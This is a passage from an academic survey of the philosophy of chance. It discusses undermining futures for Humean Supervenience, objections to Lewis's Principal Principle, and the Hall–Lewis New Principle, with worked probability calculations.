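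It also distorts what you should believe if the theory is false. Suppose that your credence in U, given T, is 0.2. If U is true, the undermining futures get zero credence. For your overall credence in them to be 0.625, your credence in them on the supposition that U is false must be 0.625 / 0.8, or about 0.78. But if frequentism is false, the coin is just a fair coin, and the natural credence is 0.625. Vranas accepts the general result behind this, which is that if the information that U is true is inadmissible, so is the information that U is false. The Principal Principle therefore applies to people who are undecided about Humeanism, but not to those who have made up their minds either way.

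### Is Humean Supervenience necessary?

Vranas's main objection fails if Humean Supervenience holds in every possible world. Briggs thinks it does, once we separate it from Lewis's assumption that all the basic qualities belong to points or point-sized things. That assumption is empirical and may well be wrong, since quantum mechanics seems to require properties that belong to several particles together but to none of them separately. Briggs's version requires only that laws, dispositions and chances depend on the distribution of non-modal properties, whatever the size of the things that have them. Vranas's unlocated stuff is then no counterexample, because the world that contains it differs from ours in its non-modal properties, so its chances may differ too.

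Briggs argues that this broader thesis would be necessary because, if we can construct laws out of ordinary facts, basic laws would be redundant in any world. The usual motive for the thesis is a general doubt about necessary connections between distinct things. This doubt is philosophical, so if the thesis is true, we should be able to know it by reflection.

Levinstein and Spencer (2024), in *Bigger, Badder Bugs*, also assume that Humean Supervenience is necessary if true. They ask whether it is compatible with various rules that tie credence to chance, some of them weaker than the Principal Principle. They note that for two of these rules, a contingent version of the thesis would make little difference. One can suppose that the thesis is true, update both the credences and the chances on that supposition, and then ask whether the updated credences should still follow the updated chances.

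Beebee (2000), in *The Non-Governing Conception of Laws of Nature*, describes a possible contingent version of Humeanism about laws. We could define laws by what they do, such as explaining events and supporting claims about what would have happened. The regularities of the best system might do these things in our world, while relations between universals, or the rules by which God runs the universe, might do them in another. Beebee knew of nobody who had defended this view, and took Humeanism about laws to be a claim about all possible worlds.

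A similar view of chance would suit Vranas but would be awkward for anyone who shares Lewis's complaint about basic chances. If we can't understand how knowing a basic quantity could constrain belief in our world, it is hard to see how it could in another world.

Vranas's second objection would hold even if everyone could know by reflection that the best-system account was true. To know that a particular future would undermine the chances, one must also know which system would be best if that future came about. Nobody has an exact formula for determining the best system, so perhaps nobody can know by reflection alone that F conflicts with H and T.

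Briggs grants that this position is consistent but finds it odd for a Humean to hold. Someone who knew the whole mosaic and all the norms of reasonable belief would know which credences were reasonable, or at least that some were unreasonable. Because chance is so closely tied to credence, that person should be able to rule out some chance theories. The lack of a formula also matters less in extreme cases, such as the world with ten million heads and little else.

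### Evidence that nobody could have

Roberts (2001), in *Undermining Undermined*, defends Humean Supervenience without revising the concept of chance. He intends his defence to serve both those who think that the thesis is necessary and those who think that it is contingent. As Briggs explains it, Roberts relies on the averaging rule for people who are unsure of the chances:

C(A given E) = Σ C(the chance of A is x, given E) × x

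The sum covers every possible value x, and E must be evidence that a finite being could obtain. Such evidence never settles the exact chances. Any measured half-life, for example, has a margin of error. Nobody will ever have the complete history of the world and its exact chance theory as evidence, so the derivation cannot begin. Roberts gives up the premise that we may apply the Principal Principle to someone who is given both H and T.

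Briggs objects that a credence can be conditional on something no one could learn. The statistician with the trick coin never learns for certain that its bias is 0.3, but she still needs a credence in seven heads supposing that it is. Without such credences, she can't use Bayes' theorem to compare the two possible biases.

Roberts's averaging rule also seems to need the Principal Principle for its own support. The mathematics of probability tells us only that

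C(A given E) = Σ C(the chance of A is x, given E) × C(A given E and that the chance of A is x)

To get Roberts's rule from this, we have to replace the last term with x, which the Principal Principle allows. Briggs sees no reason to accept the rule without the principle.

The rule also fails in the four-toss world, even for someone with no evidence about the chances. Suppose you accept simple frequentism and give a credence of 1/5 to each of the five possible theories. The chance of no heads under these theories is 1, 81/256, 1/16, 1/256 and 0, so the rule sets your credence in no heads to the average, about 0.277. But on simple frequentism, there are no heads if and only if the chance of heads is 0, and your credence in that theory is 0.2. You therefore have two different credences in what you know to be the same thing.

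Changing the starting credences hardly helps. Let p be your credence that the chance of heads is 0. Averaging makes your credence in getting no heads equal to p plus a contribution from every other theory that allows four tails in a row. The total must equal p, so those contributions must all be zero, which means you can't give any credence to the three theories on which the tosses are chancy. The result is the same with ten million tosses, since a fair coin still has some chance of landing tails every time. So it would not help Roberts to reply that nobody will ever have evidence that history contains only four tosses.

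### Chance talk that states no facts

John Halpin and Barry Ward accept Lewis's sparse picture of the world but are anti-realists about chance: they deny that chances are part of the objective facts. Halpin makes laws and chances relative to a perspective on the world. Ward defends projectivism, the view that someone who says heads has a chance of 1/2 is endorsing a norm, roughly that people should give heads a credence of 1/2.

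A norm doesn't describe events, so no list of events can contradict it. Ward therefore pairs possible courses of history with possible norms, and allows a history of ten million heads to go with the norm for a fair coin. Ward also uses these pairs to solve the Frege–Geach problem. For projectivists, this is the problem of explaining what chance statements mean inside longer sentences whose speaker doesn't endorse any norm about the coin, such as "if the chance is 1/2, the bet is fair".

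Humeans who give up the premise that an undermining future is incompatible with the chance theory must accept that there is no plain fact about whether the half-life of tritium is twelve years or twelve minutes. Laws and causation, which in Lewis's system depend on the chances, would also become less factual.

Briggs argued in 2009 that giving up realism about chance cannot avoid the contradiction, because the contradiction comes from the sparse picture of the world. It requires only Thau's point that a complete record of outcomes would reveal the chances. In Ward's terms, anyone who had that record would know which norms it was reasonable to endorse. If the record showed ten million heads and nothing else relevant to the coin, they would hardly endorse a credence of 1/2 in heads on each toss. So a reasonable person gives no credence to ten million heads together with a chance of 1/2, but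 the Principal Principle requires a tiny positive credence in those heads, given that chance. These credences conflict whether or not statements about chance describe facts.

Briggs thinks the same argument may count against instrumentalist theories, where the chances depend on which betting rules have the best results in actual history. If every toss in history lands heads, the best rule is to bet everything on heads, and anyone who knew the results could work that out.

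In a 2013 reply, Halpin agreed that Briggs had found a new challenge for Humeans, about belief rather than metaphysics, but argued that both kinds of anti-realism can meet it if we consider what is possible as far as a person knows. An anti-realist could also insist that even someone who knows the whole record may reasonably endorse a chance of 1/2 after ten million heads. But then two people who agree about every event in history could reasonably disagree about the half-life of tritium, and in a world that consists only of the mosaic, it is hard to say what they would be disagreeing about.

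## How does conditioning on the chance theory remove the contradiction?

If none of the other premises is easy to give up, the fault may lie in the Principal Principle or in how Lewis applied it. A Humean has good reason to say that the chance theory T is inadmissible, since it rules out any undermining future. The principle would then not apply to someone who knows T, so the contradiction would not arise.

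But this reasoning also applies to ordinary facts about chance. If you know that a coin's chance of heads is 1/2, you know that the future won't be one that would have made the chance something else. So if chance facts are inadmissible whenever they reveal something about the future, nobody who knows a chance can use the principle to set a credence by it. Lewis seemed to have to accept either the contradiction or a principle that never applies.

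### Nearly admissible evidence

Thau found a way to avoid the contradiction in *Undermining and admissibility* (1994). Lewis had treated evidence as simply admissible or inadmissible at a given time, but Thau pointed out that admissibility also depends on the proposition whose chance is being considered. In an example from Briggs, the news that it will rain in London tomorrow may be admissible with respect to tomorrow's lottery, but it is certainly inadmissible with respect to whether it will rain there.

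Admissibility also comes in degrees, because evidence can reveal a lot about an outcome or hardly anything. T rules out the flood of short-lived tritium, but it provides almost no information about whether one particular tritium atom will decay this year, since either result is compatible with T and barely affects the overall record. The old principle is therefore badly wrong about the flood but very nearly right about the atom. Lewis accepted this in 1994 and concluded that everyday reasoning about chance could go on as before.

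Many propositions fall between these two. Schwarz gives the example of 80% of the first ten million coin tosses landing heads. That may be compatible with a chance of 1/2 if enough tosses follow, but it still counts against that chance.

Carl Hoefer proposed keeping the old principle as an exact rule but applying it only to propositions too weak to undermine the chances. Briggs shows, with an example of two coins, that this also leads to contradictions. The same happens in the four-toss world. According to T, which gives heads a chance of 1/2, the chance that the first two tosses both land heads is 1/4. This outcome does not undermine T, because the last two tosses may still land tails. Each of the other five pairs of tosses also has a 1/4 chance of both landing heads. T guarantees that exactly one of the six pairs will both land heads, so your credences in these six outcomes, given T, should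 add up to 1. But the old principle makes them add up to 1½.

### The New Principle

So the old principle can still serve as an approximation, but a Humean needs to know what it approximates. Lewis took the answer from Ned Hall, who presented it in *Correcting the guide to objective chance* (1994). Their papers and Thau's appeared in the same issue of the journal *Mind*.

The old principle, in the form that uses H and T, is

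C(A given H and T) = P(A)

The left side takes both H and T into account. The right side takes H into account, because P is the present chance function and past events have a chance of 1. But P does not take T for granted unless P(T) = 1, and in the four-toss world P(T) is only 0.375. The old principle therefore asks someone who knows T to match chances that leave T open. The New Principle corrects this by conditioning on T on both sides:

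C(A given H and T) = P(A given T)

The right side is a conditional chance, P(A and T) / P(T). This quotient makes sense only if T itself has a chance, which some philosophers deny.

An undermining future F can't be true together with H and T, so credence in F given H and T is 0. For the same reason, P(F and T) is 0, and so is P(F given T). Both sides of the New Principle are therefore 0, which removes the contradiction. F still has a positive chance, but someone who knows T no longer has to set their credence in F equal to that chance. Lewis says that by conditioning on T "we ignore undermining futures".

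*The New Principle* (2006), a set of seminar notes, shows that we need to assume the rule only for the beginning of the world. Let P₀ be the chance function before anything has happened, and suppose that C(A given T) = P₀(A given T) for every proposition A. Credences and chances then agree given T, so they still agree after we condition both on the same history H. The chances at a later time are the initial chances conditional on history up to then, so the New Principle also holds at every later time.

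The Old and New Principles agree about every proposition if and only if P(T) = 1. If P(T) = 1, conditioning on T changes nothing. Conversely, if the principles agree about every proposition, they agree about T itself, so P(T) = P(T given T) = 1. People who think that chances are basic propensities generally hold that the true chance theory has no chance of being false, so they can accept the New Principle without changing their credences.

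If P(T) is less than 1, Bayes' theorem gives the size of the correction:

P(A given T) = P(A) × P(T given A) / P(T)

Credence in A should be higher than the chance of A if A would make T more likely, and lower if A would make T less likely. In the four-toss world, before the first toss, the results are as follows:

| Proposition A | Chance of A | Chance of T, given A | Credence in A, given T |
|---|---|---|---|
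| Heads on the first toss | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| Heads on both of the first two tosses | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| One head and one tail in the first two tosses | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Four heads | 1/16 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly two heads in four tosses | 3/8 | 1 | 1 |

One can check these by counting. T leaves six possible sequences, all with the same chance, so each gets a credence of 1/6. Three of them begin with heads, but only one begins with two heads. After heads, heads, tails, the New Principle also correctly gives another head a credence of 0.

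The correction is never larger than 1 − P(T). In the world of 1,000 tosses where anything from 450 to 550 heads makes the chance 1/2, T is almost certain to be true, so any credence that follows the New Principle differs from the chance by at most 0.14 percentage points. Lewis used a calculation with 10,002 cases to illustrate how slight the difference usually is.

### Analysts and databases

A rule designed to avoid a contradiction may seem ad hoc unless there is an independent reason to accept it. Hall (2004), in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, denies that having to modify the Principal Principle is a serious problem for Humeans. He treats chance as a kind of expert and asks how we should defer to experts in general.

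Some experts are valuable because they know more than we do. Hall calls them database experts, and Briggs's example is an eyewitness to a crime. If you know nothing relevant that she doesn't, you should adopt her credences. Analyst experts are better than we are at judging evidence, though we may have evidence that they lack. Suppose that a specialist thinks you probably have a certain disease but hasn't seen this morning's blood test. You should ask how likely she would think the disease was given the test result, rather than adopt her present opinion.

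Hall thinks chance is like an analyst, an expert you defer to for skill in evaluating evidence. The present chances already reflect the whole history H, but they leave open whether the chance theory T is true, so T may add information. If you are reasoning on the supposition that T is true, you should therefore set your credence in A to the chance of A given T, as the New Principle requires, rather than to the unconditional chance, which doesn't take that supposition into account.

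*Conditional Chance and Warranted Credence* develops a similar idea into a full account of chance. On this account, the chances at a time are the credences of a perfect inductive reasoner who knows everything that can be known at that time. Such chances would not change if we conditioned them on further truths about the past. The paper points out that Lewis in 1980 also required chances not to change when conditioned on truths about how chance depends on history. Undermining violates this stronger requirement.

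Briggs objects that a Humean has no right to Hall's picture. If the best-system account is true, the chance function depends on future outcomes as well as past ones, so it carries information about the future even if it doesn't give those outcomes a chance of 1. Briggs compares it to a "tentative eyewitness", who has seen something we haven't but won't fully commit herself. We would trust such a witness because of what she had seen, which makes her a database. *Conditional Chance and Warranted Credence* supports Briggs's point, since its ideal reasoner's credences depend only on the past and present.

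Briggs also considers how Hall might reply. Someone who already knew every proposition with a chance of 1 could still learn from the other chances. We can also learn from chances conditional on things the chance function leaves open, much as we can from an adviser's opinion about a hypothetical case. By contrast, an eyewitness is useful mainly for what she actually reports. Briggs grants these differences but thinks they do not remove the dependence on the future.

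In the four-toss world, chance resembles both kinds of expert. You can infer from the chance of 1/2 that there will be two heads, which is information about the future, but you can't infer their order. The conditional chances divide your credence equally among the six remaining sequences. You might have done the same without an expert, because the sequences differ only in their order. In the world of 1,000 tosses, however, T allows any number of heads from 450 to 550, and considerations of order don't determine how much more credence you should give to 500 heads than to 550. The New Principle does determine this, but a Humean who accepts Briggs's objection still needs a reason to trust the result.

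### Why the general rule is untidy

The old principle was easy to use because you only needed to know the chance of A. The New Principle, as stated so far, applies directly only to someone with a complete history and a complete chance theory, and nobody has either.

It can still guide people who know less, but the chance of A may no longer be enough to determine their credence. Suppose you know that T is true in the four-toss world and that two tosses have happened. You didn't see them, but you learn that at least one landed heads. Whatever the exact history, the present chance of heads on the third toss is 1/2, and your evidence concerns only the past, so the old principle gives you a credence of 1/2. But five of the six sequences are still possible, and the third toss lands heads in only two of them, so your credence should be 2/5.

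In general, if your evidence concerns only history so far and the chance theory, your credence in A should be

C(A given E) = Σ C(H and T given E) × P(A given T)

The sum covers every combination of a complete history and a chance theory that your evidence E leaves open. P is the present chance function for each combination. The old principle uses the same kind of average when you are unsure of the chances. If you know that the chance of A is x, every term contains x, so the average is x. Under the New Principle, P(A given T) can vary between combinations even if P(A) doesn't.

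One might hope for a simpler rule that conditions on the statement that the present chances are such and such, without mentioning H or T. *The New Principle* explains why this does not follow. Several combinations of history and theory may lead to the same present chances. The New Principle makes credences agree with chances given each combination, but it allows a person to disagree with the chance function about how likely the different combinations are. Levinstein and Spencer state a more general version that applies to any proposition q:

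C(A given q and P(A given q) = x) = P(A given q and P(A given q) = x)

In this version, one has to work out the chance of A on the supposition that its own conditional chance takes a certain value.

The New Principle is tidier in one respect, because it doesn't need a separate condition about admissible evidence. Suppose you have some further evidence E, which may concern the future. If we condition both sides of the New Principle on E, we get

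C(A given H, T and E) = P(A given T and E)

If E is the news that A happens, both sides are 1, as they should be.

Vranas objected to Hall's claim that the rule needs no admissibility condition, arguing that if you have already seen a coin land heads, you should be certain that it did, even supposing its chance was 1/2. Meacham (2010), in *Two Mistakes Regarding The Principal Principle*, replies that this confuses a person's present credences with their initial ones. C represents credences before any evidence, so it doesn't include your having seen the coin. That observation comes in later, as part of E.

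### Does it still deserve the name "chance"?

Masterton notes in *Understanding Admissibility* (2013) that Lewis first described the old principle as having the form of an analysis of chance, and later as stating the role something must play to count as chance. If the best system's probabilities don't obey this principle exactly, one might conclude that they are not chances and that a Humean world contains none.

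Lewis replied that the probabilities of the best system play the role of chance well enough if they obey the old principle very closely in ordinary cases. Nothing in a Humean world plays that role perfectly, so nothing perfectly deserves the name, but he thought it would be silly to deny that these probabilities were chances. *Raid! Dissolving the Big, Bad Bug* says that Lewis "fudged a little on the meaning of 'chance'".

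This defence is persuasive if the world contains countless tritium atoms, since no single decay makes much difference to the half-life. It is much weaker in the four-toss world, where the probability of two heads in a row is 1/4 but a reasonable person who knows the theory gives it a credence of 1/6. Lewis could plausibly say that a world of only four coin tosses is too small to have genuine chances.

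A Humean could also use the name "chance" for a different quantity, P*(A) = P(A given T). Jonathan Schaffer, and separately Frank Arntzenius and Hall, pointed out that if the New Principle is correct, credence in A given H and T should equal P*(A). If we call P* "chance", the old principle and Humean Supervenience are both true, and there are no undermining futures.

These new "chances" change from toss to toss even though neither the coin nor the way it is thrown changes. In the four-toss world, heads has a P* of 1/2 on the first toss. If that toss lands heads, P* for heads on the second falls to 1/3, and if the second also lands heads, P* for heads on the third is 0. The tosses are like draws without replacement from an urn that starts with two heads tickets and two tails tickets. Schaffer replies that, before any of the tosses, P* is the same for heads on each of them, and that P* is close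 to the ordinary chances early in a long history. Briggs finds this inadequate. To know an atom's P* of decaying this year, a physicist would need to know how much of the world's history had passed, and P* is not the quantity that appears in the laws. Lewis's imperfect chances are at least the same for similar coins.

### Finn's objection

Finn thinks the New Principle doesn't address the cause of the undermining problem, which is that Humean chance is circular whatever rule connects chance to credence. The chance theory T gives future events their chances, but those same events determine T. Finn concludes that either Humean Supervenience is false or chance does not exist.

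Finn supports this with two ways of reading P(A given T). On one reading, it is the chance T assigns to A. T consists of conditional statements, such as "if history so far is H, the chance of A is x", so by itself it gives A many different chances, one for each possible history. T may also carry information about which history is actual, since the mosaic determines T, but Finn argues that it should then carry information about the future too, and would reveal whether A happens instead of giving its chance.

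The chance of A conditional on the chance theory T is usually read as the quotient P(A and T) / P(T), which requires T to have a chance. Finn argues that this chance depends on the chances of future events, which themselves depend on T. Another theory of chance could assign a chance to T, but it would need a third theory to assign a chance to it, and so on without end.

The four-toss world suggests there is no vicious circle. The two heads in its mosaic fix the chance of heads, which fixes the chance of every possible sequence. P(T) is the sum of the chances of the sequences in which T is true. We don't need to know P(T) to find those chances, and P(T) plays no part in making T true. The first reading causes no trouble either. P is the present chance function, so it already reflects the actual history. T carries information about the future, but that information need not include whether A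 happens. Here it includes the number of heads but not their order.

Finn accepts much of this in footnotes, and grants in one that many different mosaics can lead to the same T, "loosening my circularity claim somewhat". But Finn presumes that most possible futures would still undermine T. That is true in the footnote's example, which uses simple frequentism. Half of the first 50 tosses have landed heads and 50 more are to come, so T stays true only if exactly 25 of these land heads, and the chance of that is about 11%. It is not true of every best-system theory. In the world of 1,000 tosses, where the best system rounds the frequency to 1/2, more than 99.8% of possible sequences leave T true.

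Another footnote discusses eternalism, the view that the future is as real as the past. An eternalist can say that the complete mosaic is already there to determine T, even though T has some present chance of being false. Lewis was an eternalist, and Finn accepts that this may rescue him, but aims the argument at every Humean. The argument does have force against Humeans who think that the future does not yet exist, because for them there is not yet a complete mosaic, and it is hard to see what else could make T true today. But the same difficulty would affect their account of laws that don't involve chances, since those laws also depend on the whole mosaic.

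Finn also claims that T can have a chance of 1 only if every particular event does. A case in Bostrom's *A Subjectivist Theory of Objective Probability* is a counterexample. A world contains 1,000 coin tosses and nothing else, and the best system sets the chance of heads at 1/2 if between 49.5% and 50.5% of the tosses land heads in no obvious order. After 995 tosses, 500 have landed heads. However the last five land, the total number of heads will be between 500 and 505, so T is already certain to be true. But the next toss has a 1/2 chance of landing heads.

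### Objections to the repaired rule

Bostrom uses this example against the New Principle. You know the history and can infer T from it, so under the principle your credence in heads on the next toss should be 1/2. But there have been five more heads than tails, and Bostrom thinks it would be reasonable to prefer a bet on heads. For all you know, the coin has a basic propensity to land heads, and the record makes a propensity slightly above 1/2 more likely than one slightly below.

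The effect is small. Suppose you were sure that the coin had some constant propensity and began by considering every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After 500 heads in 995 tosses, your credence in heads on the next toss would be 501/997, or about 50.25%, while the New Principle requires exactly 50%.

This objection does not count against the change from the old principle to the new one, because P(T) is 1 in Bostrom's example and so the two principles give the same answer. The example also depends on what it means to know T. If T states the coin's real chances, whatever those are, then someone who knows T knows that the coin has no propensity other than 1/2. Someone who takes basic propensities seriously can't infer this from the first 995 tosses. But if T states only which system best summarizes the mosaic, it leaves open whether there is also a propensity, and the extra heads may be relevant.

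Bostrom's cure is to add Humean Supervenience (HS) to what the person supposes:

C(A given H, T and HS) = P(A given T)

This puts Humean Supervenience (HS) on one side only, just as the old principle did with T. That causes no problem if the chance function already gives HS a chance of 1. The revised rule doesn't cover people who are unsure whether HS is true, so they would need another rule to connect credence with chance.

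*The New Principle* raises a different worry, about the credences that the rule would require of a convinced Humean. Suppose that in the world of 1,000 tosses, the chance of heads jumps from 1/2 to 0.55 once there are more than 550 heads, and that one sequence has one more head than another. If both are in the range for 1/2, a reasonable person must give them equal credence. If both are just above that range, the sequence with the extra head must get 11/9 times as much credence. Every reasonable person's credences must therefore change abruptly from the first pattern to the second at exactly the same number of heads.

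Nobody has an exact formula for the best system, so there may be no definite number at which the chance changes from 1/2 to 0.55. The notes conclude that it would then be indefinite which initial credences are reasonable, and that no set would clearly qualify. They suggest that this would be less worrying if there were exactly one ideal set, because it might just be vague which set that was. But as Meacham points out, Lewis did not assume that all reasonable people start with the same credences.

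## Is the conditional probability calculated correctly, and how much does it change?

Lewis's calculation with 10,002 cases is correct, and there the New Principle changes credence very little. But the example concerns only four of those cases, and the change can be much larger for other propositions.

### Lewis's 10,002 cases

The example assumes simple frequentism. So far, two thirds of the cases of a certain kind have had some property, and 10,002 cases are still to come. We can think of the cases as tosses of a bent coin and the property as landing heads. The chance theory T gives heads a chance of 2/3 on each toss, independently of the others. T is true only if the frequency of heads over all of history is 2/3, so exactly 6,668 of the remaining tosses must land heads.

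Let A be the proposition that exactly three of the next four tosses land heads. By the binomial formula,

P(A) = 4 × (2/3)^3 × (1/3) = 32/81 ≈ 0.39506

The old principle makes this your credence in A. Under the New Principle, your credence should be P(A given T), which is P(A and T) / P(T). For A and T both to be true, three of the first four tosses must land heads, and so must 6,665 of the other 9,998. The tosses are independent according to P, so

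P(A and T) = P(A) × P(6,665 heads in 9,998 tosses)

The last term is about 0.0084630. P(T), the chance of 6,668 heads in 10,002 tosses, is about 0.0084618. Therefore

P(A given T) = 0.39506 × 0.0084630 / 0.0084618 ≈ 0.39512

The admissibility quotient is the new value divided by the old one, P(A given T) / P(A). If it equals 1, T is perfectly admissible with respect to A, and the two principles agree about A. Here the quotient is about 1.00015, so your credence rises by only 0.006 percentage points.

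One can get the same answer by thinking of an urn. Put in one ticket for each remaining toss, 6,668 marked "heads" and 3,334 marked "tails", and draw four without putting any back. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, explain why this works. If the order of the results makes no difference to the probability of a sequence, then on the supposition that the whole sequence has a certain frequency of heads, every order is equally likely. The first few results then behave like draws without replacement. So

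P(A given T) = 4 × (6,668 × 6,667 × 6,666 × 3,334) / (10,002 × 10,001 × 10,000 × 9,999) ≈ 0.39512

P(A) is the probability you would get by returning each ticket before drawing the next. The urn holds so many tickets that returning them hardly matters. If you don't return them, the mix of results in a small sample tends to be slightly closer to the mix in the urn. This makes three heads in four a little more likely and four heads in four a little less likely, with a quotient of about 0.9997 for four heads.

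### An objection to the arithmetic

A statistician might object to multiplying the chance of A by the chance of the later results, as if the two were independent. Three heads in four tosses would normally change our estimate of the coin's bias, and so change the probabilities of later results. The statistician might add that the same method would have given a "probability" greater than 1 if the chance of heads had been 1/3 instead of 2/3.

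P in Lewis's calculation is the chance function just before the 10,002 tosses. It is a fixed function, not anyone's estimate, and it makes the tosses independent. Someone unsure of a coin's bias, by contrast, should treat earlier tosses as relevant to later ones. If you start by considering every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely and then see ten heads in a row, your credence in heads on the next toss should rise from 1/2 to 11/12. Lewis treats the first four tosses as independent of the other 9,998, but he doesn't treat A as independent of T. T depends on all 10,002 tosses, so A can make a slight difference to the chance of T.

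The coin's bias doesn't affect the result anyway. If each toss has a chance h of landing heads, any particular sequence with 6,668 heads has a chance of

h^6,668 × (1 − h)^3,334

This is the same for every such sequence, so given exactly 6,668 heads, all the remaining sequences are equally likely, whatever h is. In statistical terms, the number of heads is a sufficient statistic for h. Even someone who was unsure of the bias and updated their estimate after every toss would give A a credence of 0.39512 on the supposition that exactly 6,668 tosses land heads.

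Here are the results for three values of h, if we keep the requirement of 6,668 heads:

| Chance of heads, h | P(A) | Quotient | P(A given 6,668 heads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.39506 | 1.00015 | 0.39512 |
| 1/2 | 0.25000 | 1.58 | 0.39512 |
| 1/3 | 0.09877 | 4.0006 | 0.39512 |

The number greater than 1 in the last row is the quotient, not a probability. The quotient is also greater than 1 in Lewis's own example. By Bayes' theorem, it also equals P(T given A) / P(T), so its maximum is 1 / P(T), which it reaches if A guarantees that T is true. In Lewis's example, this maximum is about 118.

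The last two rows only illustrate the arithmetic, because a theory that gave heads a chance of 1/3 would not require 6,668 heads. Under simple frequentism, if a third of the earlier tosses had landed heads, the theory would require 3,334 of the remaining tosses to land heads, and the quotient for A would be about 0.9997.

### Where the correction is large

Now suppose that a world contains only 100 tosses and that T, which gives heads a chance of 1/2, is true only if exactly 50 land heads. Before the first toss, the two principles give these credences:

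| Proposition | Chance | Credence, given T | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads on the first toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Five heads in the first ten tosses | 0.246 | 0.259 | 1.05 |
| Ten heads in the first ten tosses | 0.00098 | 0.00059 | 0.61 |
| 25 heads in the first 50 tosses | 0.112 | 0.158 | 1.41 |
| 51 heads in the first 51 tosses | 4.4 × 10^−16 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 heads in all 100 tosses | 0.080 | 1 | 12.6 |

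For ten heads in a row, the new credence is about 39% lower than the old one. The chance is (1/2)^10, or about 0.00098, because the chance of heads is 1/2 on every toss. But if T is true, exactly 50 of the 100 tosses land heads, so each head leaves fewer for the remaining tosses. The probability of heads is then 50/100 for the first toss, 49/99 for the second if the first lands heads, and so on down to 41/91 for the tenth. Multiplying these ten fractions gives about 0.00059.

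The two values differ by only 0.0004, which would matter little to someone betting a pound on ten heads at even odds. The difference matters more at long odds. At 1,300 to 1, someone who follows the old principle would consider the bet favourable, because the chance of ten heads is 1 in 1,024. Someone who follows the New Principle should give ten heads a credence of about 1 in 1,685 and refuse the bet.

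The correction can also be large for a single toss if the record so far has been unusual. Adlam (2022), in *Determinism Beyond Time Evolution*, discusses laws that fix the overall frequency of an outcome directly. These laws are not Humean, because Adlam takes them to be prior to the mosaic, but someone who knows such a law should reason in the same way. Suppose that exactly 500 of a world's 1,000 tosses must land heads, and that the first 100 all land tails. Then 500 of the remaining 900 must land heads, so credence in heads on the next toss should be 5/9, or about 0.56. Adlam notes that the gambler's fallacy, the belief that heads becomes more likely after a run of tails, is not always a fallacy for someone who knows what the overall frequency must be.

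With a more ordinary record of 45 heads in the first 100 tosses, the figure would be 455/900, or about 0.506. But near the end of history, even an ordinary record can produce a large correction. If 497 of the first 990 tosses have landed heads, only three of the last ten can land heads. Credence in heads on the next toss should then be 0.3, although the chance of heads is still 1/2.

### A general bound

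Lewis's four tosses were a tiny share of the 10,002, and the record before them already matched the chance. In cases like this, there is a simple limit on how large the correction can be. Suppose that N tosses remain, that T requires the frequency of heads among them to equal the chance of heads, and that A concerns only the next k. Dümbgen, Samworth and Wellner (2019), in *Bounding distributional errors via density ratios*, compare draws with and without replacement. Their results imply that, if k − 1 is at most half of N,

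|P(A given T) − P(A)| ≤ (k − 1) / N

They prove this for the number of heads, but it also holds for claims about order, because under both ways of drawing, all orders with the same number of heads are equally likely.

In Lewis's example, the limit is 3/10,002, or about 0.0003. The true difference for three heads in four is 0.00006, and the difference for any other claim about those four tosses is at most about 0.0001. For the first ten tosses in the world of 100, the limit is 0.09, and the largest true difference is about 0.026. If a billion tosses remain, the probability of even a claim about the next million can change by at most 0.001. This supports Lewis's view that scientists can keep using the old principle for any sample they are likely to collect, provided the chance process continues long enough.

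Dümbgen and colleagues also limit the ratio between the two probabilities, which is more informative about unlikely events. Under the same conditions, the admissibility quotient can't exceed

1 / (1 − (k − 1)/N)

This is about 1.10 for the first ten tosses in the world of 100 and about 1.0003 in Lewis's example. No similar rule stops the quotient from being very small, since T may rule A out completely, as it does when A is 51 heads in a row.

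These limits apply only when there are two possible outcomes. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980) that for c possible outcomes, the difference is at most ck/N, or 6k/N for a six-sided die. With very many outcomes, this limit is too high to be useful, and the correction may be large even for a small sample.

For example, suppose a wheel with 10,002 numbers is spun exactly 10,002 times in all of history, and each number has the same chance on every spin. Under simple frequentism, each number must come up exactly once. The chance that some number comes up twice in the first 100 spins is about 39%, for the same reason that people in a fairly small group often share a birthday. But anyone who knows T should give this a credence of 0. The old principle is badly wrong here even though the sample is less than 1% of all the spins, because T contains far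 more information about the wheel than it would about a coin tossed the same number of times.

### The chance that the theory is true

In Lewis's example, conditioning on T barely changes our credence in A, even though P(T) is only about 0.0085. The size of the change depends on how much A changes the chance of T, and three heads in four tosses change it only from 0.0084618 to 0.0084630. Credence in T itself rises from about 0.0085 to 1.

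The general limit on the correction, 1 − P(T), is too loose to be useful here because it allows a change of up to 0.99. The limit from sampling is 0.0003, which is over 3,000 times smaller.

When N tosses remain and the frequency of heads among them must match the chance h exactly,

P(T) ≈ 1 / √(2πNh(1 − h))

So P(T) gets smaller as N grows, but the correction to credences about a small sample shrinks even faster. With a million tosses of a fair coin, P(T) is about 0.0008, while credence in any claim about the first four tosses can change by at most 0.000003.

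With infinitely many tosses, there would be no correction. As Adlam points out, drawing without replacement from an infinite collection is mathematically the same as drawing with replacement. T would then have to be about the limit of the frequency as the tosses go on. By the law of large numbers, the frequency for a fair coin approaches 1/2 with chance 1, so P(T) would be 1.

P(T) is also much higher if the best system rounds the frequency. Suppose that 2/3 would remain the best value if between 6,568 and 6,768 of the remaining tosses landed heads, so that the frequency could differ from 2/3 by about one percentage point either way. P(T) would then be about 0.97, and the quotient for three heads in four would fall from 1.00015 to about 1.00003.

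Rounding also narrows the gap between credence and chance in the small world. If anything from 40 to 60 heads in 100 tosses made the chance of heads 1/2, T would have about a 96% chance of being true. Given T, credence in ten heads in the first ten tosses would be about 0.00089, much closer to the chance of 0.00098 than the earlier 0.00059.

Corrections can still be large when the frequency is near the edge of the permitted range. Adlam makes a similar point about laws that fix a frequency only approximately: after enough results of one kind, the remaining results must be mostly of the other kind. If the first 80 tosses in the 100-toss world include 60 heads, T can be true only if the last 20 all land tails. The next toss still has a 1/2 chance of landing heads, but anyone who knows the record and T should give heads a credence of 0.

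## Can a chance function say how probable its own theory is?

If P(A given T) is defined as a quotient with P(T) as the denominator, the New Principle works only if the chance theory T itself has a chance. Chance functions assign numbers to coin tosses and atomic decays, but it is less obvious that one could assign a number to the proposition that it is itself the correct chance function.

### The chance of a theory of chance

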